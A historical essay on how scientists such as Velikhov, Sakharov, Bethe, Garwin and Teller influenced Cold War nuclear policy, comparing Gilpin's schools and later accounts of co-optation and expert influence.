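Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist born in 1935, spent his career at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy and led Soviet research on fusion power. He became a vice president of the Academy of Sciences in 1978 and advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. He also joined the disarmament talks, where he and Richard Garwin discussed cutting each country's arsenal from tens of thousands of warheads to 2,000 and then 1,000. Much of what is known about his role comes from *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), which four of his friends and collaborators wrote after his death.

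Around 1980 Velikhov took part in a Central Committee review that rejected a Soviet proposal for missile interceptors in orbit as too expensive and too easy to attack. He therefore knew the main objections when Reagan announced SDI in March 1983. He responded by founding the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Its leading members included Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet space research institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a specialist on the United States.

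The committee studied how well an American space defense might work and whether it would tempt either side to strike first. It concluded that the Soviet Union did not need an SDI of its own, because it could counter the American system with decoys, mines placed near the satellites, or missiles whose engines burned out sooner, all for much less than the defense would cost. Carter and the APS panel made similar technical points in the United States. In Moscow, these points were arguments for spending less on the space weapons that the Soviet weapons industry wanted to build. The committee did not win that argument outright, and in May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test model of an orbiting laser station, which failed to reach orbit.

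The committee also published an appeal to the world's scientists, which was useful propaganda against SDI. The Federation of American Scientists was the only American group to reply directly. It had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science, mainly over Sakharov's treatment, but its leaders accepted Velikhov's invitation and went to Moscow in November 1983, as Physics Today recounts. They had to choose between supporting a colleague in exile and talking to the Soviet scientist most likely to reach the next leader. Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to London in 1984, and Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

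### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On August 6, 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019) suggests that Gorbachev may have had Khrushchev's 1958 halt in mind. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen on Niels Bohr's ideas, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In 1963 the Soviet Union had refused even the inspections that Kennedy needed for a complete test ban.

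Velikhov helped organize a meeting in Moscow in May 1986. He had just come from Chernobyl, where he had received a large dose of radiation while helping to contain the reactor accident. At the meeting, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed seismic monitoring stations around the nuclear test sites of both the United States and the Soviet Union. Velikhov signed the agreement for the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the group's chairman signed for the Americans, but neither government was a party to it.

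Members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, strongly opposed letting the Americans in before Soviet scientists could go to Nevada. But the seismologist Charles Archambeau had recruited a team, and by July it was taking measurements less than 200 kilometers from the test site. On August 8 Representative Edward Markey showed the first recording on the floor of the House. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union continued its own halt.

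American testing continued, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The project had more effect on verification than on testing. Gronlund credits Velikhov, Sagdeev, von Hippel and especially Cochran with proposing the joint experiment of 1988, in which each country measured the other's explosions. The experiment helped settle a long dispute over how to verify compliance with the 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Congress ordered a halt to American testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

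The decision to admit the seismologists is the clearest case of a Soviet scientist influencing policy. It broke with decades of secrecy, its date is known, and Velikhov both suggested the idea and signed the agreement. The main accounts come from participants, but Markey's seismic recording is in the congressional record.

### Sakharov's return and the missile "package"

Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986. Velikhov was then planning an international forum on nuclear disarmament for February, and his American friends think the forum put overwhelming pressure on the Politburo to release Sakharov in time for it. Sakharov expected the government to use his attendance for propaganda, but he went because he had not been able to speak in public for years.

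Sakharov spoke against Gorbachev's policy of treating arms control as a package, in which Gorbachev would agree to cuts only if Reagan confined SDI to the laboratory. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the two leaders had discussed halving their long-range nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down when Reagan refused to accept that limit on SDI.

Sakharov's *Of Arms and Reforms* gives his speeches in full. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. His technical objections largely matched those of Velikhov's committee. He then addressed the best argument for the package, which was that a defense useless against thousands of missiles might work against the smaller number left after deep cuts.

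He answered that if the Soviet Union cut its missiles first, Congress would probably lose interest in SDI, and both countries would be safer. If the United States deployed SDI anyway, the Soviet Union could stop the cuts, build mobile missiles and develop weapons against satellites, for about the cost of continuing the existing arms race. So Gorbachev could gain a lot by dropping the package and would risk little. The argument depends on the Soviet Union having time to react, which it would have had, because the United States would have needed years to put hundreds of armed stations into orbit, in full view.

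Pravda, the party newspaper, reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but not his criticism of the package. On February 28, two weeks after the forum opened, Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on medium-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed that December.

Velikhov's friends write that Sakharov's speech helped persuade the Politburo because he made the argument in public and nobody had an effective answer. They add that Velikhov and Sagdeev had already been telling Gorbachev the same thing in private. Yet Sakharov recalled that Velikhov and Kokoshin argued at length against some of his ideas during the forum. Both accounts can be true if Velikhov defended official policy in public while trying to change it from inside, much as American presidents expected their science advisers to do.

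Gorbachev was also hearing the argument from politicians. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum on February 25, after a visit by Henry Kissinger, Harold Brown and other prominent Americans. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) says the memorandum contains the most powerful single argument for untying the package. Gorbachev's first step was smaller than Sakharov had proposed. Moscow kept the link between SDI and long-range missiles until 1989.

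### Whether the scientists or Gorbachev's own aims did the work

Evangelista made the fullest case for the scientists in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He studied Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defense and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Gorbachev, and concluded that scientists and activists working across borders had repeatedly helped to change it. He argued that outsiders had little chance of being heard because a few men at the top made security policy, but that if a scientist with foreign contacts won over the leader, the leader could act quickly and overrule the generals. Critics in the United States could reach Congress and the press far more easily, but opponents of arms control there had many more ways to block them.

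The theory fits the case of the seismometers well. Velikhov needed only Gorbachev's support to get Americans into Kazakhstan, while the Americans could use their recordings to win a vote in the House and still not stop American tests. The theory also explains why Sakharov failed to stop the duplicate test of 1962 even though he was right about it, since Khrushchev disagreed with him and he had nobody else to appeal to.

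A rival view is that Gorbachev would have done much the same without the scientists. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 (National Security Archive, 2016), so he already wanted deep cuts. Military spending was straining the Soviet economy, which gave any leader a reason to seek them. A leader who wants to disarm will also look for advisers who agree with him, so Gorbachev may have given Velikhov access because they already agreed. Cahn met the same difficulty in explaining the views of American advisers on missile defense.

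Economic strain explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less, but not why he let an American environmental group monitor his test site. The economy was also weak under his predecessors, who kept the secrecy and the spending. The scientists' influence is easiest to see in the methods he chose, such as unilateral openness and separate agreements. His wish to end the arms race came from a wider range of sources. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, traced their "new thinking" to the Russell-Einstein manifesto, but politicians looking back may prefer to credit a respected document rather than a shortage of money.

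Velikhov had more influence on identifiable decisions than Sakharov did, and he suffered much less for it. He kept his posts under Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, and under Vladimir Putin he became the first chairman of the Civic Chamber, an official body meant to connect citizens with the government. He never had to break with a leader in public. Sakharov lost his work, his privacy and seven years of freedom. His suffering made him credible to people who distrusted every Soviet official, and by 1987 he could tell the government in front of the foreign press that it was wrong, but only because Gorbachev had allowed him to come home.

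## Classifications of scientists' positions on nuclear weapons

Velikhov and Sakharov both thought SDI would fail, but they disagreed about how Gorbachev should respond to it. American scientists had had similar disputes since 1945. In the best-known explanation, *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), the political scientist Robert Gilpin divided the scientists into three schools that differed over politics more than physics.

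### Gilpin's three schools

| School | Soviet Union | Technical progress | Arms race | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A rival that faces the same danger and might accept inspection | Other countries will soon match any American lead | The main danger, so agreement must come first | Linus Pauling |
| Finite containment | A hostile power to deter, but also to bargain with | Beyond some point, stronger weapons add little | Dangerous, but governments can limit it | J. Robert Oppenheimer |
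| Infinite containment | A closed, aggressive state that would cheat | Nobody can stop it, so the United States must stay ahead | A result of the political conflict, which will last as long as the conflict does | Edward Teller |

The control school is the oldest. In the Federation of American Scientists article *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Charles Ferguson, then the federation's president, traces it to the Franck Report of 1945. He thinks it survives partly in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 to promote nuclear power and guard against its military use.

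Finite containment grew out of the control school in the late 1940s, as scientists lost hope that Moscow would agree to international control. There was no sharp line between the two. In a September 1947 speech at the National War College, Oppenheimer still praised the "soundness" of the American control proposals, but he said that deep conflicts of interest with the Soviet Union were destroying the basis for them.

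Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the main figures of the infinite-containment school, did not reject international control in principle, but in Gilpin's account they thought it possible only "in a completely open world". Many scientists of this school strongly favored declassifying nuclear secrets if nations first united to prevent the military use of nuclear energy, or if peaceful nations had enough weapons to deter an aggressor. In 1950 a congressional aide recorded Teller's view that it was foolish to hope for control while the existing Soviet government lasted. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, Teller conceded that the United States should still make the right moves in seeking an agreement.

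Teller and the control school could imagine a similar final settlement, but they disagreed about whether an arms agreement could come before political change or only after it.

### How scientists with the same data disagreed

The scheme works best on the test ban. Physicists could calculate how much a large cavity would muffle an underground explosion, but not whether Soviet leaders would dig one, how much they would gain from secret tests, or whether that gain would be worse than several more years of open testing.

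In *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962), Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command headquarters, concluded that both sides of the test-ban debate claimed scientific support for positions that were unavoidably political. He quotes Hans Bethe and Edward Teller. Bethe accepted the theory of decoupling, which held that a large underground cavity could muffle a nuclear test. But in August 1960, after meeting Soviet scientists in Geneva, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that he believed the Russians were "sincere in wanting the test-cessation agreement". Teller thought a complete ban "could be neither policed nor enforced" and would leave American security dependent on Russian honesty.

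Scientists divided in the same way over fallout in the winter of 1961–62, when President Kennedy was deciding whether to resume atmospheric testing. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, found that the two sides' scientific analyses differed little. The two sides disagreed over how much moral weight to give the harm. Teller wrote that it was "not worth worrying about".

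They also disagreed about how many weapons were enough. Opponents of the tests thought the United States could already devastate the Soviet Union and needed nothing more. Teller wanted lighter warheads, which would make American missiles more mobile and more likely to survive an attack. These views correspond to finite and infinite containment, respectively. Kennedy approved a limited series of tests but offered to cancel it if the Soviet Union signed a complete ban first.

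Gilpin developed the scheme while studying these disputes, so it is not surprising that it fits them. More than half his book concerns the test ban. The scheme also leaves out disagreements about evidence, such as the rival seismic formulas of 1959.

### Scientists who moved

In Gilpin's terms, Oppenheimer moved from control to finite containment because he no longer thought the Soviet Union would accept international control, although he still preferred it.

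Herbert York is harder to explain with Gilpin's scheme, which classifies scientists by their beliefs about the Soviet Union and has no separate category for beliefs about their own government. York joined the critics of the arms race without having come to trust the Soviet Union. He objected to how American engineers and contractors had sold weapons.

Applying the scheme to Andrei Sakharov requires reversing it to ask what he believed about the United States. Even then, he does not fit neatly into any one school. Like Teller, he thought lasting peace depended on open societies, but his appeals of 1967 and 1987 show that he did not want to wait for Soviet society to open before limiting weapons.

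### Scientists who fit badly

Leo Szilard and Teller disagreed about most things, but both expected mutual deterrence to fail. Szilard thought that deterrence and the arms race were leading to war, probably within ten years. Teller thought deterrence ignored how different Soviet and American aims were. Szilard also proposed, in a half-serious story of 1961, that Russia keep and guard hydrogen bombs under fifteen American cities, and that the United States do the same in Russia. This would be an international agreement based on a permanent threat, so it doesn't belong to any one school.

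Teller was also less consistently warlike than his label suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that he opposed striking back on warning alone, even if the United States was certain that enemy bombs were on the way.

A rival scheme, published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1966, had eight schools instead of Gilpin's three. It sorted people mainly by what they thought nuclear weapons were for, from no use at all to winning a war. The article arranged the schools in a nearly closed circle because people at both extremes saw only either-or choices, such as disarming or being killed. It separated some people whom Gilpin's scheme would probably put together. It placed Teller with strategists who wanted to keep pressure on the Soviet Union through constant technical advances, and Harold Agnew, later director of Los Alamos, with those who would use small nuclear weapons in battle. Agnew had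 asked what difference it made whether one destroyed a bridge with a nuclear weapon or with "axes and shovels".

Even with the extra categories, some people were hard to classify. The article listed Bethe among those who bridged two schools, one that would keep only a minimum deterrent and another that wanted the United States to reduce tension through unilateral steps. It cautioned against taking the divisions too rigidly.

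The historian Benjamin Wilson raises a more basic objection to sorting scientists by what they said. He told the Harvard Gazette that advocates of arms control used the idea of strategic stability inconsistently, often to justify policies they wanted for other reasons. They also worked hard to dismiss disarmament, arguing that nobody could verify it and that the first country to rearm would gain a great advantage. Wilson points out that this argument was convenient for the military research organizations they represented.

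If Wilson is right, finite and infinite containment were partly two ways of defending continued weapons research. He argues persuasively that both schools left disarmament out of serious discussion. But the choice between them mattered. Oppenheimer's committee advised against building the hydrogen bomb, and Bethe campaigned against a missile defense that the government wanted to deploy.

### Whether Gilpin was neutral

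Gilpin argued that scientists cannot in practice separate technical advice from political choice. He wanted advisers and officials to recognize that an adviser speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed citizen. The economist Robert Levine agreed but accused Gilpin of ignoring his own lesson.

In *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review for *The New Leader* in November 1962, Levine called Gilpin's book first-rate but thought it had one major blemish. Gilpin denied that anyone could be objective about policy, so Levine thought he should have told readers where he stood. Levine judged Gilpin's position on the test ban "clearly closer" to Teller's than to that of the finite-containment school, though he allowed that Gilpin might be right. Gilpin took some delight in showing how the Soviet diplomat Semyon Tsarapkin outmaneuvered the Americans in Geneva. He also called an account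 from the other side partisan, although Levine considered it no less objective than Gilpin's.

The physicist Eugene Wigner disagreed. In *Review of "American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy"* (Wigner 2001, a reprint), he judged that Gilpin had tried to be impartial and had succeeded. Wigner knew many of the scientists and found few errors, so his opinion is some evidence that the book is factually accurate. It is weaker evidence that the book is neutral, because Wigner later joined Teller in supporting Safeguard and may have missed assumptions that he shared with Gilpin.

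Neither review shows that Gilpin put anyone in the wrong school. His leaning matters more when he judges which school understood the Soviet Union better. The word "infinite" in his name for Teller's school was also not especially flattering, since few people would describe their own policy that way.

Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, reviewed a collection of essays edited by Gilpin and Christopher Wright. In the review, *Scientists and Government* (Zuckerman, 1964), he thought most of the contributors wrote as if scientists were interchangeable, but he credited a chapter by the political scientist Warner Schilling with showing that scientists "are not all the same kind of animal". Only one of the ten contributors seemed to have served on the advisory committees they were describing.

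### Schilling's habits of mind

Schilling (1962), in *Scientists, Foreign Policy, and Politics*, described habits of thought that scientists bring to policy whichever side they take. They include:

- wanting to take on the whole problem, not just the technical part;
- preferring radically new weapons to improvements in old ones;
- pursuing a technology because it is interesting;
- expecting simple solutions to political problems, whether through idealistic plans or through force;
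- longing for the open, international science of the years before the war.

He gave several examples of scientists taking on the whole problem. At MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory, when officials told one scientist that the reason for a request was Washington's concern, he would work on something else until they explained the problem. In 1935 the British government asked Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could destroy aircraft or their crews. He answered that they apparently could not, but that defenders would first have to find the aircraft, and radio waves might help with that. This suggestion led to radar.

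Officials did not always welcome scientists looking beyond their assigned work. General Groves kept his scientists' work separate partly because he feared that if they saw the whole project, "they would never do their own job". At Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954, Gordon Gray asked the physicist Jerrold Zacharias whether, if a hypothetical electronics study began to make recommendations on foreign policy, it would be improper for a defense official to tell the scientists to stick to electronics. Zacharias replied that he would not direct such a restricted project.

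Gilpin classified scientists by their political positions, so a scientist normally belongs to one school at a time. A scientist from any school can have several of the habits Schilling described. These habits help explain why Oppenheimer stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb once it had an elegant design, although his view of the Soviet Union had not obviously changed. He may also have had a political reason, because a workable design made a Soviet bomb more likely.

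Schilling also noted that scientists lacked the armed forces' tradition of civilian control. Levine similarly wrote that soldiers had long accepted that elected officials make the final choice, while physical scientists were still learning to do so.

### Insiders and outsiders

Neither list takes account of where a scientist gave advice. The following grid adds that distinction. The dates matter because several people changed roles.

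| School | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Oppenheimer (1946) | Pauling (1957) |
| Finite containment | Oppenheimer (1949), Bethe (1958), Jerome Wiesner (1961–1963) | Bethe (1968), York (1970) |
| Infinite containment | John Foster (1965–1973) | Teller (1962) |

Gilpin's reviewers identify the schools to which Pauling, Oppenheimer, Bethe and Teller belonged. Wiesner, York and Foster are classified by their positions on nuclear testing and missile defense, and Foster's classification is the least certain.

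The grid shows that insiders did not always favor more weapons. In early 1962 Wiesner opposed atmospheric tests from inside the White House, while Teller argued for them in a book and three magazine articles. The grid has no insider from the control school after 1946. According to Levine, Gilpin thought this school had been powerless for a decade and was regaining a voice only by joining the supporters of finite containment.

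The government responded to outsiders differently depending on how they argued. *Containing science*, a dissertation on scientists who challenged nuclear weapons, finds that the government questioned the loyalty of some who gave moral reasons. When challengers gave strictly technical reasons, the government promoted equally technical objections from scientists who favored the weapons. A government that can call on more than one school of thought can usually find a qualified scientist to support its policy.

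Some scientists fit neither column. Bethe was still a senior government adviser when he published his 1968 article against missile defense. Frank von Hippel and his colleagues were outsiders in Washington, but they had better access to the Soviet leadership than to their own president. After 1985, as *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* recounts, they learned that the Soviet academicians they had been meeting were advising Gorbachev.

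### What the schools can predict

If we put Teller in the infinite-containment school because he opposed a test ban, we cannot also use that label to explain why he opposed it. A fairer test is whether a scientist's position before Gilpin's book appeared in 1962 predicts what that scientist did afterward.

On that test, the scheme does fairly well for its leading figures. Teller opposed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and supported Safeguard in 1969, and Bethe took the other side both times. The scheme is less useful for people with weaker public commitments. Someone who knew only that Harold Brown had directed Livermore would probably not have expected him to testify in favor of the treaty.

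Beliefs about the Soviet Union may also explain less than Gilpin thought. The Soviet Union resumed testing a year after Bethe vouched for its sincerity, but he continued to support a ban. He also favored a ban because he thought little could be learned from further tests, and the 1963 treaty required less trust than a complete ban.

An official's institution may predict their position as well as their school of thought does. In the debate over atmospheric tests, the Joint Chiefs wanted to resume testing, the State Department was opposed, and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted tests with limits. Jacobson and Stein note that these divisions resembled earlier ones over the test-ban negotiations.

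A classification based on disagreement also cannot help an official whose experts all agree but are wrong. Schilling gave the example of the German physicists who concluded that no country could build an atomic bomb during World War II. He admitted he had no useful procedure to suggest for that case.

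## What the nuclear cases show about influence, co-optation and credibility

Gilpin's schools describe what scientists wanted, but not why some got it and others didn't. This table compares the eight cases on conditions that might explain the difference.

| Case | Route | Access | Aim shared with decision-maker? | Public channel | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1944–1954 | Private appeals, lobbying, official advice | Uneven, best in 1949 | Rarely | None until Hiroshima, then Congress and the press | Civilian control; hydrogen bomb went ahead | Oppenheimer's clearance |
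| PSAC, 1957–1973 | White House advice | Good under Eisenhower, poor under Johnson | Mostly under Eisenhower | Through members who spoke for themselves | Missile defense delayed, later limited by treaty | Abolition |
| Test-ban scientists, 1958–1963 | Advice, technical talks, petitions | Good for insiders | In part | Yes | Tests moved underground | Pauling's subpoena |
| Laboratory physicists, 1958–1981 | Pentagon posts, laboratory directorships | Very good | Usually | Testimony to Congress | Some weapons canceled; Carter's test ban shortened | Little |
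| JASON, since 1960 | Commissioned studies | Through sponsors | With McNamara, not Johnson | Little | Sensor barrier built, bombing continued | Protests, a lost contract |
| OTA, 1972–1995 | Studies for Congress | Secret data | Not with Reagan on SDI | Published reports | SDI continued | Charges of bias |
| American Physical Society, 1983–1987 | Its own study | Secret data, on negotiated terms | No | Yes, after security review | No clear change in SDI | Charges of bias |
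| Soviet scientists, 1955–1987 | Weapons work, the Academy | Direct for a few | Velikhov often, Sakharov seldom | Almost none before 1987 | American seismologists admitted | Sakharov's exile |

Access alone was not enough. Oppenheimer's committee had a majority of the AEC's commissioners on its side in 1949, and former science advisers met with President Johnson in 1967, but neither group got the decision it wanted. Scientists did better when the person deciding already wanted something similar. Apart from those cases, their clearest successes, in 1946 and on the supersonic transport, came through Congress.

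Evidence that a leader shared his advisers' aim has to date from before their advice, because a leader who takes advice will look as if he had agreed with it all along. There is some evidence of this kind for Gorbachev, who halted Soviet tests in August 1985, two months before Velikhov suggested letting foreigners monitor the test site. Eisenhower's view of missile defense before PSAC advised him is less clear.

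### Whether only decision-makers count

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied four attempts by Szilard, Bohr and their colleagues on the Manhattan Project: to gain more say in running the project, to prevent the use of the bomb on Japan, to convince Truman that the Soviet Union would soon have its own, and to bring nuclear weapons under international control. All four failed, although the scientists had prestige, expertise, good arguments and introductions to powerful people. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarizes the strong form of Burja and Lerangis's thesis as "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker".

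Bohr's experience shows that an adviser can persuade a leader and still lose to someone who sees the leader later. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviets and expected Churchill to come around. The next month, Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Hyde Park note rejecting the idea.

The 1946 fight over civilian control fits Burja and Lerangis's thesis worst, because the younger scientists who won it held no office. Burja and Lerangis could reply that one success does not make lobbying reliable, but holding office was not reliable either. Herbert York could not stop the Saturn rocket even as head of Pentagon research, and Kennedy and Carter both wanted a complete test ban but could not get one. The strong thesis assumes there is one person who is "the decision-maker", but in these cases the power to decide was often split among a president, the armed services and a third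 of the Senate.

Bohr and Szilard had also taken on unusually hard tasks. Stalin would probably have rejected international control whoever proposed it, so that failure is little evidence that advisers are weak. Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the thesis, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they work with. This version fits the record better, but it is also much easier to confirm, because almost any failure can be blamed in hindsight on a poor understanding of an institution.

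### Whether experts supplied the ideas

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives experts a larger role. He describes the Americans who developed arms control as an "epistemic community", a network of people with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. There had never been a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to base their expectations of one on theory.

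Jerome Wiesner's path into this community illustrates such a shared belief. In 1957 he directed the staff of a government study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. He became convinced that protecting them was not feasible, because the Soviet Union would try to match whatever the United States did. If that is true, each side gains more from limiting weapons than from building defenses.

In Adler's account, the experts worked out such ideas at home, the American government selected some of them as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the ABM Treaty of 1972. He describes the expert community as an alliance of several factions that had common rivals but did not need to agree on everything, which roughly fits the range of people who opposed missile defense. He does not treat the experts as unusually wise, and he quotes the historian Margaret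 Gowing, who found the scientists of the atomic era "remarkably like the politicians".

This explains how advisers can lose every policy argument and still supply the concepts officials later use, which Burja and Lerangis leave out. In the 1967 speech announcing the Sentinel missile defense, McNamara warned of the "mad momentum" of nuclear weaponry and argued that a heavier system would only provoke the Soviets to build more missiles. He had adopted the scientists' theory while announcing a decision they opposed, and five years later the theory was incorporated in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

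SDI is the hardest case for Adler. If governments had absorbed the idea that national defenses are dangerous, Reagan should not have been able to propose one eleven years after the ABM Treaty, or keep it funded over the objections of much of the same community. The treaty outlasted his presidency, which suggests that the idea had taken hold more firmly in law and among officials than in the White House.

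Benjamin Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that American strategists were talking about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they talked about "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side is tempted to strike first. If so, the theory of strategic stability did not produce the policy of hiding missiles in silos and submarines. But it could still have influenced the ABM Treaty, because a country can protect its missiles without agreeing to leave its cities undefended.

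Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, takes a position between them. She credits stability analysis with some innovative proposals, constructive negotiations and successful campaigns for ratification, but thinks it has become "more of a hindrance than a help" because it treats arms control as a mostly technical way of making deterrence safer. Stability analysis may therefore be a poor guide now, even though it was influential in 1972.

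### Whether the state contained its critics

Paul Rubinson's *Containing science* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Adler's. Rubinson argues that the American government neutralized scientists who wanted disarmament by attacking their credibility. The government questioned their loyalty, promoted rival experts and sometimes took over their arguments. Scientists also weakened themselves, because their professional image as objective, apolitical experts made activism awkward. The result, in his words, was "the consistent defeat of scientists' dissent".

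Each method has a clear example. In *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, von Hippel (2014) mentions 23 partly declassified volumes of FBI files on the Federation of American Scientists alone. When senators asked for independent supporters of the Safeguard missile defense system in 1969, the Pentagon gave them a list of names. The 1963 test ban addressed fallout, the most popular objection to testing, but let the weapons laboratories continue testing underground.

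The missile-defense dispute is the case that least supports Rubinson's claim that scientists were consistently defeated. Even with its own rival experts, the Nixon administration managed only a tie in the Senate, and three years later it signed the ABM Treaty. Whether this counts against Rubinson depends on which of the scientists' goals is considered. Those who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons lost every time, but those who wanted to stop a particular system or keep atomic energy out of military control sometimes won.

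The claim that officials absorbed their critics' arguments is also hard to test, because either response to a scientist's argument can be read as supporting it. Rejection can be read as containing the scientist, and partial acceptance as absorbing the argument. To tell absorption from ordinary compromise, a historian would need evidence that officials made concessions to quiet the critics. The Joint Chiefs bargained hard to protect underground tests when they set conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty, but those conditions were aimed at Kennedy and the Senate more than at Pauling.

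Promoting rival experts raises a similar difficulty, because a government that prefers one sincere expert to another may just be choosing whose advice to take. Teller, for example, believed what he told the Senate, and he would have found an audience without official help.

Rubinson also concludes that the Cold War ended on terms unrelated to scientists and nuclear weapons. That is at least arguable for the United States, which is his subject, but much harder to defend for the Soviet Union, where Velikhov was advising Gorbachev.

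### Whether insiders need outsiders

Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* argues that scientists' influence depends largely on publicity. A president can ignore a secret report without consequence, and officials can even cite the scientists who wrote it as supporters. Once other scientists make the same argument in public, members of Congress can ask about it and the officials have to answer. On this view, the confidential advisers of the 1960s needed people like William Shurcliff, who fought the supersonic transport with public information, as much as they needed their security clearances.

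Missile defense strongly supports this. PSAC's technical case was much the same in 1967, when it failed to persuade Johnson, as in 1969, when it divided the Senate. The difference was that by 1969 Garwin and Bethe had published it and voters had a reason to read it.

Scientists have sometimes succeeded without publicity. Velikhov got his way over the seismometers by private persuasion, in a country where nobody could have campaigned for them, and Nixon's renunciation of toxins was another quiet success. Publicity has also failed to change policy. OTA and the American Physical Society published detailed findings about SDI, and newspapers covered them, but Congress kept funding the program at about the same rate. Publicity seems to work only when a body can overrule the executive and its members will lose votes if they don't. Soviet scientists had neither condition. American critics of SDI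 had Congress, but voters had no local reason to punish its members, because the beam weapons would be in space rather than near their homes.

Outside critics also depended on insiders. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin* recalls that his name on a paper "inoculated" its other writers against the charge that their physics was irrelevant because they lacked secret information. Everyone knew Garwin had seen it. The most effective public critics in these cases were often people who also held security clearances, so the government could have weakened the outsiders by revoking a few of them. These critics' independence also deserves a closer look than their admirers have usually given it.

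### Wilson's charge against the arms controllers

Garwin and von Hippel remembered Bethe in *In Memoriam* as "a citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race". Wilson attacks this picture of Bethe, Garwin and arms-control advisers in general in *Strange Stability* (2025). He calls them "R&D elites" and says their advice always favored more research.

Matias describes Wilson's book as centered on a doctrine of "development without deployment", under which a scientist could oppose putting a weapon into service and still favor paying laboratories to work on it. Public opposition therefore did little harm to the research establishment. According to Matias, Wilson also found that the draft Bethe and Garwin first sent *Scientific American* supported the missile defense that their 1968 article opposed, and that the magazine's editors steered them to the other side. Younger scientists then took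 Bethe and Garwin as models without knowing that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

The argument has impressed some specialists. In an endorsement for the publisher, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls the book perhaps the first truly historical account of the liberal defense scientists and accepts that the defense complex co-opted them. Wilson repeated the charge against Bethe and Garwin in January 2026 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which atomic scientists founded. The magazine then published four hostile replies, two from people close to the accused, von Hippel and Garwin's son Tom, and the others from Herbert Lin and the historian Barton Bernstein.

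Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, went through the documents and made several specific objections:

- In 1960 PSAC wrote that there "may be valid arguments" for an early missile-defense system. Wilson reported that there were valid arguments.
- Wilson read a letter of Bethe's from that October as recommending $335 million for missile defense. Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks that Bethe may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.
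- Wilson quoted a PSAC panel's report of 1965 without its warning, on the third page of 18, that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage".
- In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator against Safeguard and told them, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard".

The last point is the strongest evidence against the idea that Garwin hid his work on missile defense. It is not conclusive, because the letter came sixteen months after the article and covered technical work rather than payments. Bernstein doubts that Garwin, who worked for IBM, was a paid consultant for any outside defense contractor after about 1952. He does not deny that Bethe was, but asks why Wilson assumes that the money shaped Bethe's views. Wilson wrote that it was hard to say why the two men accepted the magazine's changes, but then wrote that they "seem to have calculated"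 that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. Bernstein is right that the second statement needs more evidence, given the uncertainty Wilson admits in the first.

This quarrel may come partly from treating the defense of cities and the defense of missile sites as the same thing. Bernstein points out that the 1968 article left room for a light system. A different Bernstein, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, had read the article in 1980 as allowing that a defense might work for a single point such as a missile site, and Bethe told senators much the same. If Bethe thought that silos could perhaps be defended but cities could not, he might well have written both a draft that looked favorable to missile defense and an article that looked hostile to it.

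The test ban is a better check on Wilson's broader claim, because a complete ban would have restricted weapons research itself. Bethe campaigned for one for years despite the laboratories' opposition. Wilson could fairly reply that Bethe's 1958 panel favored a ban partly because it would preserve the American lead, but an adviser whose first loyalty was to the research budget would hardly have campaigned for one.

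Wilson also holds that the arms controllers pushed disarmament aside. Adler offers a less sinister explanation, that scientists who generally favored disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. They may have been wrong to expect it to be temporary, and that misjudgment would have helped the weapons laboratories as much as a corrupt bargain would have.

The government did change course on deployment, so Bethe and Garwin don't fit the definition of co-optation well. Wilson's argument is strong on research, where the government mostly did not change course.

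### Limits of the evidence

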